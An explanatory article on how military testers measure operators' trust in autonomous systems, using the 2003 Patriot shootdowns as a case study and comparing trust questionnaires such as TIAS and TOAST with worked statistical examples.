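# Measuring operators' trust in autonomous systems and its effect on human-machine team performance

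## What trust in a machine is and why testers measure it

Trust in automation is a person's attitude toward a machine they depend on to get something done when it might fail them. People who operate drones, robotic vehicles and missile defences vary widely in how much they trust them. The armed forces that buy this equipment try to measure trust during testing, usually with a questionnaire, because operators will let a poor machine's mistakes through if they trust it and will waste a good machine if they don't. Researchers have worked on measuring trust for decades but still disagree about what a trust score should include and whether a high score is desirable.

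### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles at those classified as hostile. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

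The first aircraft, on 23 March, was a Royal Air Force Tornado. The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. The Tornado was descending towards its base with an IFF fault that its own crew did not know about.

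Commanders reacted by keeping launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a missile was fired. The second shootdown happened in early April, while this precaution was in place. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how in *Patriot Wars*. Radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screens. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor's own seeker found a Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

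Sources disagree on whether the operators could have prevented this. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for military testers, hold that in both cases the operators had the ability and time to see that the tracks were not missiles, and could have stopped the launch or destroyed the interceptor in flight. An Army board reached much the same conclusion about the tactical director and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight bias. Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, also doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better, since the IFF failures left them little time and information.

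The answer probably differs between the two incidents. For the Tornado, the British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew needed only to doubt the symbol for a few more seconds. The F/A-18 incident is harder to describe as a failure to question the machine, because the director never decided to shoot. He believed the false track enough to prepare for it, but he had forgotten, or had never known, that the batteries would fire once their launchers were ready.

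The Ministry of Defence found that instructors taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and drilled them on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, explained that such training had once made sense because crews under a heavy missile attack have no time to question the software's decisions. In 30 days in Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so almost everything a Patriot radar detected was friendly. Success added to the problem, as FlightGlobal reported that the battery that hit the Tornado had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. Hawley judged that the whole Army, not only the crews, had come to trust Patriot naively after the 1991 Gulf War. The technology need not be at fault.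 CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, concludes that an organisation's doctrine, training and certification can create over-reliance.

Trust was only one cause among several. The British inquiry also blamed very broad criteria for what counted as an anti-radiation missile, communications equipment that was still in transit from the United States, missing IFF codes at the battery and the fault aboard the Tornado. The published summaries of the two official inquiries contain no measurement of any operator's trust. The investigators inferred it from the training syllabus and from the fact that the crew fired. That inference is weak because friendly fire has other causes. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet in December 2024, investigators found that the ship's identification equipment had been failing for weeks (Air Force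 Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025). Testers measure trust partly to avoid having to infer it after an accident.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can refer to how good the machine is, how good the operator thinks it is, or how the operator acts. The Patriot case shows why testers distinguish between the three.

Trustworthiness is how far a machine deserves trust for a given task in given conditions. It is a property of the machine in use, and the same machine can be very trustworthy for one task and barely trustworthy for another. For example, the Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine ballistic missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, but in the same weeks Patriot twice attacked its own side.

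Most of the field starts from the definition in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. Because of these two conditions, an operator who can check every output at leisure and loses nothing when one is wrong has little need for trust in this sense, whatever they report on a questionnaire.

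In research on organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, regardless of whether one can monitor or control it. This was the most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote, but they object that it treats trust as an intention. They draw on a model by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a Patriot operator believes that the software identified yesterday's missile correctly (belief), feels that it will protect the battery (attitude), plans to fire when it next shows a missile (intention) and fires (behaviour). Other factors, such as workload or the operator's confidence in their own skill, can intervene at each step. Answers to a questionnaire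 item such as "would you let the system engage?" reflect all of these at once.

Mayer's definition is closer to what a commander wants to know, but Lee and See's is better for testing. Testers want to find out whether trust leads people to use a machine, and if they defined trust to include willingness to use it, they would be assuming part of the answer.

An operator relies on a machine by letting it act or following its output. Reliance often doesn't match trust: operators may rely on a machine they distrust, or not rely on one they trust. Ding quotes Hawley on an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could change its settings. The Army had paid for it and fielded it anyway, and soldiers relied on it because they were under orders to use it "whether they like it or not". Overload has a similar effect, and Razin and Alexander warn that an interface can cause it by explaining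 too much: operators with no attention to spare go along with the machine because they cannot do anything else. For example, an operator with fifty tracks on the screen and a minute to deal with them will accept most of the software's labels, whether or not they believe them.

Operators can also trust a system without relying on it. In Iraq, after the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A crew that trusted the system completely could no longer act on that trust. Lee and See point out that more ordinary obstacles can also prevent reliance. An operator who trusts the automation may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A drone pilot who trusts the autopilot may still fly a two-minute hop by hand because entering the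 route would take three minutes.

A log of how often people switched the machine on does not measure how much they trusted it. High trust is not good in itself, either. Over-trust means trusting the machine more than it warrants, and under-trust means trusting it less. Researchers use the term "calibration" for how well people's trust matches what the machine warrants.

### When a person and a machine make a team

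Much of the recent military interest is in intelligent machines meant to work as partners to their operators. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) described this partnership as the US military's aim, but judged that most systems at the time were still tools.

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one autonomous machine that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) gives evaluators three conditions for distinguishing such a team from a person using a tool. The person and the machine must pursue the same goal, each must be able to change the situation, and they must coordinate their actions. A tool takes inputs rather than goals, needs direct instruction and performs only its assigned function.

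Wojton and colleagues give the example of a search of a collapsed building. A drone looks for survivors from above and alerts a ground robot, which pulls them out and carries them to a human medic. Each member could pass its own test and the rescue could still go badly. For instance, the drone might report people faster than the robot can carry them, and the robot might then fetch the nearest instead of the most badly injured. They conclude that evaluators cannot predict the team's performance from what they know of its members, and must measure the team as well. Counting rescued survivors is not enough either, because a team can succeed in one search despite a weakness that will cause problems in the next.

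The medic in this example cannot see what the drone detects and has to take its choice of where to search more or less on trust, whereas someone using a tool can usually look for themselves.

It is doubtful that the Patriot crew and software met these conditions for a team in 2003. Both served the same goal and could affect the outcome, but Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it gave operators very few points at which to influence the software's decisions. They could let it run or stop it, which left little room for coordination.

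### What the two kinds of tester have to decide

Test and evaluation is the formal process of checking whether a system works, and it comes in two kinds. Developmental tests serve the builders. Testers decide whether the machine performs as its designers intended, what needs fixing, and whether it is ready for soldiers to try. In operational tests, typical operators use the machine in realistic conditions, and testers decide whether they can carry out their mission with it.

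The difference matters for trust because a machine can pass developmental testing and fail operational testing. Razin and Alexander describe a system that is 93 percent accurate at a task that is not the one the operator thinks it is doing, or not the one the operator needs. A developmental tester with access to the algorithm may see nothing wrong, but an operational tester will find the problem if real operators take part and have enough time with the machine to form a view of it. A developmental tester may also need to see how the algorithm works, while an operator mostly needs to know what it is for and when it will do it.

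The Army's tests of Patriot missed many wartime conditions, and crews did not learn of a risk that the tests did find. Before the war, Razin and Alexander report, testers had fired at aircraft in a few intercept tests, tracked tens of live passes and run hundreds of simulated flights. Tens of thousands of real sorties followed, many with features that no test had included. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, notes that operational testing had revealed that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operator training. Measuring the crews' trust might have shown that they did not know what the testers knew about the system's trustworthiness.

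It is unclear whether anyone would have acted on such a finding. Ding argues more broadly that the usual way of buying military software brings operators in at the end, when changing the design costs too much. If that is right, measuring trust only in the operational test will mostly lead to changes in training and warnings, and developmental testers have a reason to bring operators in sooner.

### The statistics of a questionnaire

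Razin and Alexander count more than 60 published surveys of trust in machines. In a typical survey, the operator rates their agreement with statements about the machine from 1 to 7, and the score is the average of those ratings. Arguments over which survey to use involve four statistical ideas. In the invented figures below, five operators have rated a drone on two statements, and a tester has then counted how many of the drone's ten alerts each operator followed.

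| Operator | "I can count on the drone" | "The drone is dependable" | Alerts followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 7 |

**Correlation** measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which both rise together). The two statements here correlate at 0.8, so operators who agree with one tend to agree with the other. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent. A correlation does not show what causes what. If trust and use rise together, trust may increase use, or a good machine may increase both.

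**Factor analysis** looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that could have produced the correlations among the statements in a survey. For example, a survey might have three statements on whether a drone does its job well and three on whether the operator understands it. If answers correlate at 0.7 within each group of statements and at 0.2 across the groups, one factor cannot reproduce the pattern, but two can. The correlation between those two factors is 0.2 divided by 0.7, or about 0.29, so they appear to be different things. If the correlation across the groups were 0.65 instead, the factors would correlate at about 0.93, and a tester would lose very little information by treating them as one. In an exploratory analysis, researchers derive the grouping from the data, while in a confirmatory analysis they fix it beforehand and check how well it fits.

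**Internal consistency** is the extent to which the statements in a score hang together, and the usual index is Cronbach's alpha. If every statement varies by the same amount, alpha depends only on the number of statements, k, and their average correlation, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the two statements in the table, alpha is 1.6 / 1.8, or 0.89, and researchers commonly accept anything above 0.7. But a high alpha does not show whether trust has one dimension or several. For example, a survey might have twelve statements in two groups of six, with answers that correlate at 0.6 within each group and at zero between them. This survey measures two unrelated things, yet the average correlation over all pairs is 0.27 and alpha is 0.82.

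**Criterion validity** is the extent to which a score predicts something outside the questionnaire. In the table, the correlation between each operator's average rating and the alerts followed is 0.34. The ratings therefore account for only about 11 percent of the variation in what the operators did, even though the two statements agree very well with each other. With only five operators, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be strongly positive, zero or negative. The tester must also choose the criterion with care, because following alerts is a form of reliance, which helps the mission only when the alerts are right.

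Researchers disagree about what testers should measure. Some want one overall score, because an operator's answers to different questions about a machine tend to rise and fall together. Others would score several kinds of trust separately, since an operator can think a machine competent without understanding it or believing that it will act within the rules. A third group puts less weight on what operators report and would record how they use the machine and how their bodies react to it. A fourth group holds that a level of trust means little until the tester compares it with what the machine can do.

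## The case for one overall trust score

An operator may have many reasons for trusting a drone, but they either let it act or take over. Supporters of a single score argue that a single attitude lies behind this decision, however many beliefs feed into it. They get some support from the model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) use to sort existing measures in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. Trust is only one of the model's six components. Beliefs about the machine's ability, integrity and benevolence come before trust, and risky actions come after it. If the model is right, a questionnaire that scores competence and honesty separately measures reasons for trust, and a tester who wants to know whether the operator trusts the machine should ask directly.

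The quickest way to measure trust is to ask one question. Participants in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) answered "How much do you trust the AI system?" on a scale from no trust at all to complete trust. Answering takes a few seconds, so a tester can ask repeatedly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images with an automated aid and marked their trust on a line after each of 40 trials. A twelve-item questionnaire after each trial would have required 480 answers per person. The repeated ratings showed that people adjusted their trust partly based on each trial's outcome, which a single rating at the end could not have revealed.

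A shared questionnaire also lets testers compare machines. The obvious candidate is the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS), which has twelve items and usually yields one score. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers use it more than any other published questionnaire on trust in automation, and Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, counted at least 100 reports that used it unaltered. Researchers also check new questionnaires against it. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026), the trust items of a new scale correlated with the TIAS at 0.67. Even this strong correlation accounts for only 45 percent of the variation, so testers cannot swap one trust questionnaire for another and expect comparable scores.

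### How a list of words became a scale

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the TIAS for the US Air Force and reported it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), then in a journal in 2000. Earlier questionnaires reflected their authors' theories of trust. Jian and colleagues wanted to base theirs on what people mean by the word, so they ran three experiments.

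Jian and colleagues concluded that distrust is the opposite of trust, so one scale can cover both. They began with seven graduate students in linguistics or English, who described trust and distrust and judged words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. This left 96 words. Then 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Some considered trust in general, some trust between people, and some trust in automated systems. For automated systems, the words' average ratings for trust and for distrust correlated at −0.95.

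In the last experiment, 30 people, ten for each kind of trust, rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of 30 words. Jian and colleagues then ran a cluster analysis, which joins the most similar words first and then merges them into larger groups. They stopped at 12 clusters and wrote a statement for each. For example, "cruel" and "harm" became a statement about harmful outcomes, and "beware", in a cluster by itself, became "I am wary of the system".

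Nobody in these experiments operated a machine or answered the finished questionnaire. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and asked for experiments to validate it. A database of human-robot interaction scales at George Mason University (2025) rates the scale's development at 46 percent, partly because the original paper doesn't define trust or report a test of reliability or validity.

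The database's reviewers also suspect that the items were based on the clusters for trust between people. The diagrams in the 1998 report support this suspicion, because "sneaky" and "steal", the two words behind the item about underhanded behaviour, are next to each other only in the diagram for people. The choice of clusters may matter little, because the words fell in a similar order in both diagrams, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

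### How to score it

The operator rates each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five statements express distrust, so the tester reverses them by subtracting each rating from 8, and then averages all twelve values. In this invented example, an operator has rated a drone:

| Statement | Rating | Counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system is deceptive | 2 | 6 |
| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 1 | 7 |
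| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | 3 | 5 |
| I am wary of the system | 4 | 4 |
| The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 2 | 6 |
| I am confident in the system | 5 | 5 |
| The system provides security | 4 | 4 |
| The system has integrity | 5 | 5 |
| The system is dependable | 6 | 6 |
| The system is reliable | 6 | 6 |
| I can trust the system | 5 | 5 |
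| I am familiar with the system | 3 | 3 |

The values in the last column add up to 62, so the score is 62 / 12, or 5.2. If the tester forgot to reverse the first five ratings, the same answers would give 46 / 12, or 3.8, and a fairly trusting operator would look slightly distrustful.

Some researchers don't reverse the distrust items and instead report two averages, which here would be 2.4 for distrust and 4.9 for trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) describe both practices in *To Trust or Distrust AI* and prefer two scores because they found that the trust and distrust items form separate factors. Anyone comparing a new score with a published one has to check which method produced the published score.

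### The 2025 validation and the short form

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), McGrath, Lack and colleagues tested the scale on several uses of AI in four online studies with participants in the United States. In January 2023, 270 people each read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app. The machine performed well in half of the stories and badly in the rest. For example, the bad assistant had recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data. Another 270 people read stories that varied the machine's integrity instead, with a flight booking app in place of the medical one. In these stories, the bad assistant put sponsored plans at the top of its list without disclosing that they were sponsored.

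In all six comparisons the better machine scored higher, by 1.6 to 2.3 points on the seven-point scale. Cronbach's alpha was 0.94. The score also predicted whether people said they would use the machine. For the self-driving car in the first study, age, gender, education, general willingness to trust and the version of the story together accounted for 35 percent of the variation in people's intention to use it. Adding the TIAS score raised this to 77 percent.

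These results show that the score responds to large differences in machine quality. They are weaker evidence that it predicts behaviour, because no participant used a machine. Participants rated statements such as "I can trust the system" and moments later rated others such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", so it is unsurprising that the answers agreed. McGrath and colleagues themselves call for studies of actual behaviour.

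Twelve items are too many to answer repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues also built a three-item version. They chose the items that correlated best with the rest of the scale and with people's intentions. These were the items about being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. For the drone operator above, the short score would be (5 + 6 + 5) / 3, or 5.3.

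The weakest item was "I am familiar with the system", which correlated with the total at only 0.33 to 0.39, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for "I can trust the system". This isn't surprising, since people can be very familiar with a machine they distrust. Jian and colleagues kept the word "familiarity" for continuity with older questionnaires, even though their first judges had rated it as unrelated to trust. But the 120 students then put it among the five words most closely related to trust in machines.

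In October 2023, McGrath and colleagues compared the full and short forms of the scale in two studies of the phone-plan assistant. They varied the assistant's performance in one study, with 182 people, and its integrity in the other, with 180. About half the people in each study answered the full form, and the rest answered the short one.

| Version of the assistant | Average on the full scale | Average on the short form |
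| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor performance | 3.45 | 2.66 |
| Good performance | 5.05 | 5.22 |
| Low integrity | 3.19 | 2.92 |
| High integrity | 4.79 | 5.30 |

Scores for good and bad assistants differed by about 2.5 points on the short form, compared with 1.6 on the full scale, and the short form predicted intentions about as well. But scores from the two forms are not interchangeable. If a tester used the short form during a mission and the full scale at the end, operators who distrusted the machine throughout could appear to gain most of a point of trust because the form had changed.

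The short form's alpha was 0.97. If its three items vary equally, an alpha this high implies that they correlate at about 0.92 on average, so people are answering almost the same question three times. This gives some support to testers who ask only one question. Scharowski and colleagues object that single questions suit complex attitudes poorly, and that researchers often write their own for one study, so nobody can compare the results. A tester could avoid the second problem by always asking the same question. McGrath and colleagues planned to validate a single-item measure separately.

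The studies didn't test either short measure by asking people repeatedly while they work, although that was the main reason for shortening the scale. Each participant answered once, after reading a story. An operator asked the same three questions ten times in an afternoon might repeat their earlier answers, or think about trust more than they otherwise would.

### Inflated scores, altered items and missing reasons

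Gutzwiller and colleagues tested in 2019 whether the TIAS biases people's answers, and found that the original form skews them toward positive ratings. One possible reason is that seven items express trust and only five express distrust, so a person who gives a mild 5 to everything scores 4.2 instead of the midpoint of 4. A larger effect may come from the items about deception and underhanded behaviour. Few operators would accuse a faulty drone of either, and disagreeing with these items raises the trust score. An operator who rates both items 1 and gives the worst possible answer to the other ten still scores 2, compared with 1 on the short form. The 2023 results fit this explanation, since people rated bad assistants higher on the full scale than on the short form. The order of the items may matter too, because all five distrust items come before the first trust item.

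Defenders of the scale can reply that a bias that affects two machines' scores equally largely cancels out when a tester compares them. This is a good reply as long as scores don't bunch up near the top of the scale, but it doesn't help a tester who wants to know whether 5.2 is high. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) recommends giving such testers comparison data from other machines and operators.

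A comparison also requires everyone to use the same items, and often they don't. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI modify the questionnaires they use. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines changes to the TIAS, warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it. Even the short form has already changed. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) rated "I could trust the AI tool", and then used similar statements to rate the supporting information that came with its answers.

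Naming the machine in the questions is probably harmless, since McGrath and colleagues replaced "system" with "AI assistant" in the short form and still got consistent answers. Asking about the supporting information separately is useful, because an operator may trust a drone's camera more than its route planner. But dropping items, changing their meaning or using a five-point answer scale produces a different measure, and the tester can't compare its scores with published ones. *Trust in automated vehicles* advises keeping the original wording and answer scale where possible. A tester who must change them should report the exact form and give the same form to the operators of every machine in the comparison.

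The hardest objection to answer is that a single score hides the reason behind it. In the 2023 studies, the assistant that had given bad advice averaged 2.66 on the short form and the one that had hidden its sponsorship averaged 2.92. A builder would fix these two problems differently but could hardly tell from the scores which one an assistant had. McGrath and colleagues point out that scores on the short form fall when an assistant lacks integrity, even though none of its items mentions integrity. But in their story the sponsored list also led the customer to a needlessly expensive plan, so people may have marked the assistant down for the bad result.

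Supporters of a single score can answer that measuring how much operators trust a machine is a separate job from finding out why. On a two-question scale that *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) attributes to Adams and colleagues, people say whether they trust a machine and whether they are prepared to rely on it, and can add an explanation in their own words. A tester can also collect explanations with a trust score, or interview the operators whose scores are unusually low. This works for a handful of operators, but with hundreds, someone has to sort the explanations into categories, and it may have been better to ask about those categories from the start.

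### When a single score is enough

A single score suits a test that compares systems under the same conditions. For example, a tester might split 40 similar operators into two equal groups and have each group fly a different version of a drone's software on the same tasks. If everyone answers the same questionnaire at the same point in the session, the difference between the groups' average scores shows which version operators trust more. The full TIAS makes sense at the end of such a session, especially if the tester wants to compare the results with published ones.

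An overall score also suits a test that follows the same operators over time. Operators can complete the short form in a pause between tasks, or answer a single question when even three would interrupt the work. If the score drops after a drone loses its signal, the tester knows to ask about that event afterwards.

A single score is a poor choice when the tester has to tell the builders what to change. It also can't show by itself that operators trust a machine enough to field it, because Jian and colleagues set no pass mark and the right level would depend on how well the machine performs the task.

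## The case for measuring several kinds of trust

Operators may give a search drone a middling trust score because they have watched it miss people, because they don't understand why it flies where it does, or because they suspect its makers designed it for another job. Researchers who prefer separate scores argue that testers need to know which reason applies, because the remedies differ. A drone that misses people needs a better detector. If operators can't follow what the drone is doing, a clearer display or another day of training would help more and probably cost less.

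Supporters of a single score may object, following Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, that these are reasons for trust rather than kinds of trust. This dispute is partly about words. Malle and Ullman (2023) largely concede the point in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* when they describe their own five-part questionnaire as a measure of "perceived trustworthiness". A tester needs to know whether operators can think well of a machine in one respect and badly of it in another, and whether anyone would act differently on learning this.

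### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See compared more than a dozen earlier accounts of what trust is based on, many of them about trust between people, and reduced them to three bases. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable, predictable and capable it has been. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

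An operator can lack one basis for trust and still have the other two. For example, an operator may understand how a search drone's heat camera detects people in collapsed buildings, and know that the drone was designed for this work, but have seen it miss three of the last ten people. The missing basis is performance, so the builders have to improve the drone.

Another operator has seen the drone find all ten. But it keeps leaving the building where someone last heard a survivor calling, and the operator can't work out why. It may have already ruled that building out, or it may be avoiding smoke. The operator calls it back each time, which slows the search. This operator doesn't trust the drone's process, and a line on the display giving the drone's reason might be enough to fix that.

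A third operator has a drone with an excellent record in drills and understands its camera well, but has learned that its makers designed it to find lost walkers on open hillsides. The operator doesn't know whether they considered concrete that stays warm after a fire. This is a doubt about the drone's purpose, and no display can resolve it. Someone has to test the drone in rubble or tell operators to use it only on hillsides.

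Lee and See expect the bases of trust to influence each other, because people fill gaps in what they know. An operator who has seen only good results may assume that the method behind them is sound. Trust that rests on several bases should also be steadier than trust that rests on one, so testers have a reason to look at separate scores even when overall trust is high. If two crews both score 6, but one trusts the drone only because of a run of good results, that crew's trust may collapse the first time the drone does something odd.

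The timing of the questionnaire also affects the answers. Lee and See cite a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust in that purpose. This suggests that a questionnaire given straight after a briefing will mostly measure the briefing's effect on trust.

### A scale with a score for each basis

Chancey, Handley and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, measured the three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose) with a questionnaire adapted from Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust Scale (2000). That scale has 25 statements in five groups, of which Chancey and colleagues used three. They measured performance with the statements on perceived reliability, such as "The system performs reliably", and process with those on perceived understandability, such as "It is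 easy to follow what the system does". They measured purpose with the group that Madsen and Gregor called faith. *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* (2020) reprints all 25 statements.

Faith corresponds only loosely to purpose. Lee and See link the two, since someone who trusts another person's motives will give them the benefit of the doubt. But the faith statements are about believing the system's advice without knowing that it is right, believing it over oneself when uncertain, and staying confident when its advice is unusual. None of them mentions why the system was built. The operator with the hillside drone might score low on these statements, but so might any careful operator. A very high score could even be a warning, because a Patriot crew that agreed strongly with all five would fire even when the symbol on the screen looked strange.

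Chancey's (2016) dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, tested whether the same three bases of trust are linked to different behaviour. In the experiment, 88 people flew a simulated aircraft while attending to an alarm system. The system was right 90 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other. Its mistakes were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly missed problems for the rest. Half the participants were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group.

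Chancey then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. In the high-risk groups, false alarms affected how readily people responded to the next alarm through their ratings of purpose. False alarms also affected how readily people left things alone while the system was silent, but through their ratings of process. In the low-risk groups, the ratings explained neither effect.

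This is some evidence that the bases have different effects. A tester with only an overall score would have missed the difference. But the sample becomes small once it is split by risk and by type of mistake, and a mediation analysis can't show that the ratings caused the behaviour. Another result weakens the case for measuring the bases separately. When Chancey analysed them as a chain, all the effects of false alarms started with performance. People saw the system give false alarms and then thought less of how it worked and why it was there. If that is the usual order, stopping the false alarms may fix low scores on all three bases. Missed problems didn't affect behaviour through any of the three ratings.

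### TOAST, item by item

Lee and See's bases come from theory, and a tester in the field may want something shorter that operators will put up with. Wojton, Porter and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, published the nine-statement Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020. Four statements are about whether the operator understands the system, and five are about how well it performs. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) presented the statements in random order and scored them from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more trust.

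Here are invented answers from two operators of the same search drone, with the statements grouped by the score they belong to:

| Statement | Operator A | Operator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Understanding** | | |
| I understand what the system should do | 7 | 6 |
| I understand the system's limitations | 7 | 2 |
| I understand the system's capabilities | 6 | 5 |
| I understand how the system executes tasks | 6 | 3 |
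| *Total for understanding* | *26* | *16* |
| **Performance** | | |
| The system helps me achieve my goals | 4 | 6 |
| The system performs consistently | 3 | 7 |
| The system performs the way it should | 4 | 6 |
| I feel comfortable relying on the information that the system provided | 4 | 6 |
| I am rarely surprised by how the system responds | 5 | 5 |
| *Total for performance* | *20* | *30* |

Both operators score 46 in total, so both have an overall mean of 46 / 9, or 5.11. But A averages 6.5 for understanding and 4.0 for performance, while B averages 4.0 for understanding and 6.0 for performance.

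Operator A knows the drone well and has a low opinion of it. The tester should check the flight records to find out whether A is right. If they show that the drone does behave inconsistently, the builders have to fix it. If they show that it found 19 of 20 people, the drone is fine and A is underrating it, perhaps because it performed badly one afternoon, and the tester should show A the records. Separate scores help the tester decide where to look, but the tester can't determine what is wrong from the scores alone, because they measure only what the operator believes.

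Operator B thinks the drone is excellent but rated the statement about limitations a 2. B may work for weeks without a problem, then report the building as empty when smoke blocks the heat camera's view. B needs training, or a display that warns when the drone is near its limits.

Porter and Fealing argue that a trust scale should include understanding because operators who don't know what a system can and can't do will tend to trust it too much or too little. This is a good reason to measure understanding, but a weaker reason to add it to a trust score. An operator who understands a drone perfectly and knows it to be useless would give a 7 to each of the four statements on understanding and a 1 to each of the five on performance, for a mean of 33 / 9, or 3.7. An operator who understands nothing about the drone but believes it to be flawless would have a mean of 39 / 9, or 4.3. These operators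 have opposite views on whether to use the drone, yet their means are less than a point apart. Testers who use TOAST should report its two scores and leave out the total.

Even the ranking of operators by overall score depends on a weighting that is hard to justify. Performance has five statements and understanding has four, so performance counts for slightly more in the mean of all nine. If the tester instead averaged the two scores, giving them equal weight, A would score 5.25 and B would score 5.0.

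A few of the statements are harder to classify than the headings suggest. A drone can surprise an operator because it is erratic or because the operator never learned what it does, so a low rating for the last statement could reflect a problem with either the machine or the training. "The system performs the way it should" also assumes that the operator knows how it should perform. And because all nine statements are worded so that agreeing means more trust, someone who tends to agree with statements regardless of their content will look trusting on both scores.

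The more serious problem is that people can be wrong about what they understand. The tactical director in the second Patriot shootdown didn't realise what his own order would do, but if he had filled in TOAST that morning, he might well have said that he understood how the system executes tasks. A tester can guard against this by asking a few factual questions, such as what the search drone does when it loses its signal. An operator who rates their understanding at 6 but gets three out of five answers wrong has overestimated it, and the tester would not have found that out from TOAST alone.

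Porter and Fealing give search and rescue as one use of automated systems in defence, and taking control of an aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground as another. TOAST suits both. A pilot can have a clear opinion about whether a ground-avoidance system works and whether they know when it will step in. It is less clear that these two opinions are all that matters when the machine has more to decide. (Whether TOAST scores predict use is a separate matter, and in Porter and Fealing's 2022 experiment they did not.)

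### Trusting a machine to keep to the rules

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of an AI system that selects targets in war. It finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons onto them capably and reliably, but ignores whether civilians are nearby. A second system holds back when civilians might die, and so destroys fewer vehicles. Wood argues that it makes no sense to ask which system is more trustworthy on a single scale. Trustworthiness also depends on who is using the system. A regular army unit fighting another army might trust the same very lethal drone that a peacekeeping force would find deeply untrustworthy.

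Someone who prefers to measure only performance could respond that the first system is bad at its job, because the job is to strike lawful targets and a system that ignores civilians doesn't do that. On this view, if testers make protecting civilians part of the task, integrity becomes part of performance, and five statements about performance will cover it.

Malle and Ullman argue that if a tester can specify the task completely, a single question may be enough: "Do you trust this machine to do this?" But often nobody can list everything that a machine might do to the person depending on it. People then rely on their general impression of the machine, much as they would with a new colleague. They may expect one colleague to do good work, another to answer honestly, and a third to help even if it means bending a rule. For a heat camera, the list of tasks is short, so it is enough to ask about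 performance. For a system that decides where weapons go, operators have to form some expectation about cases that no one tested.

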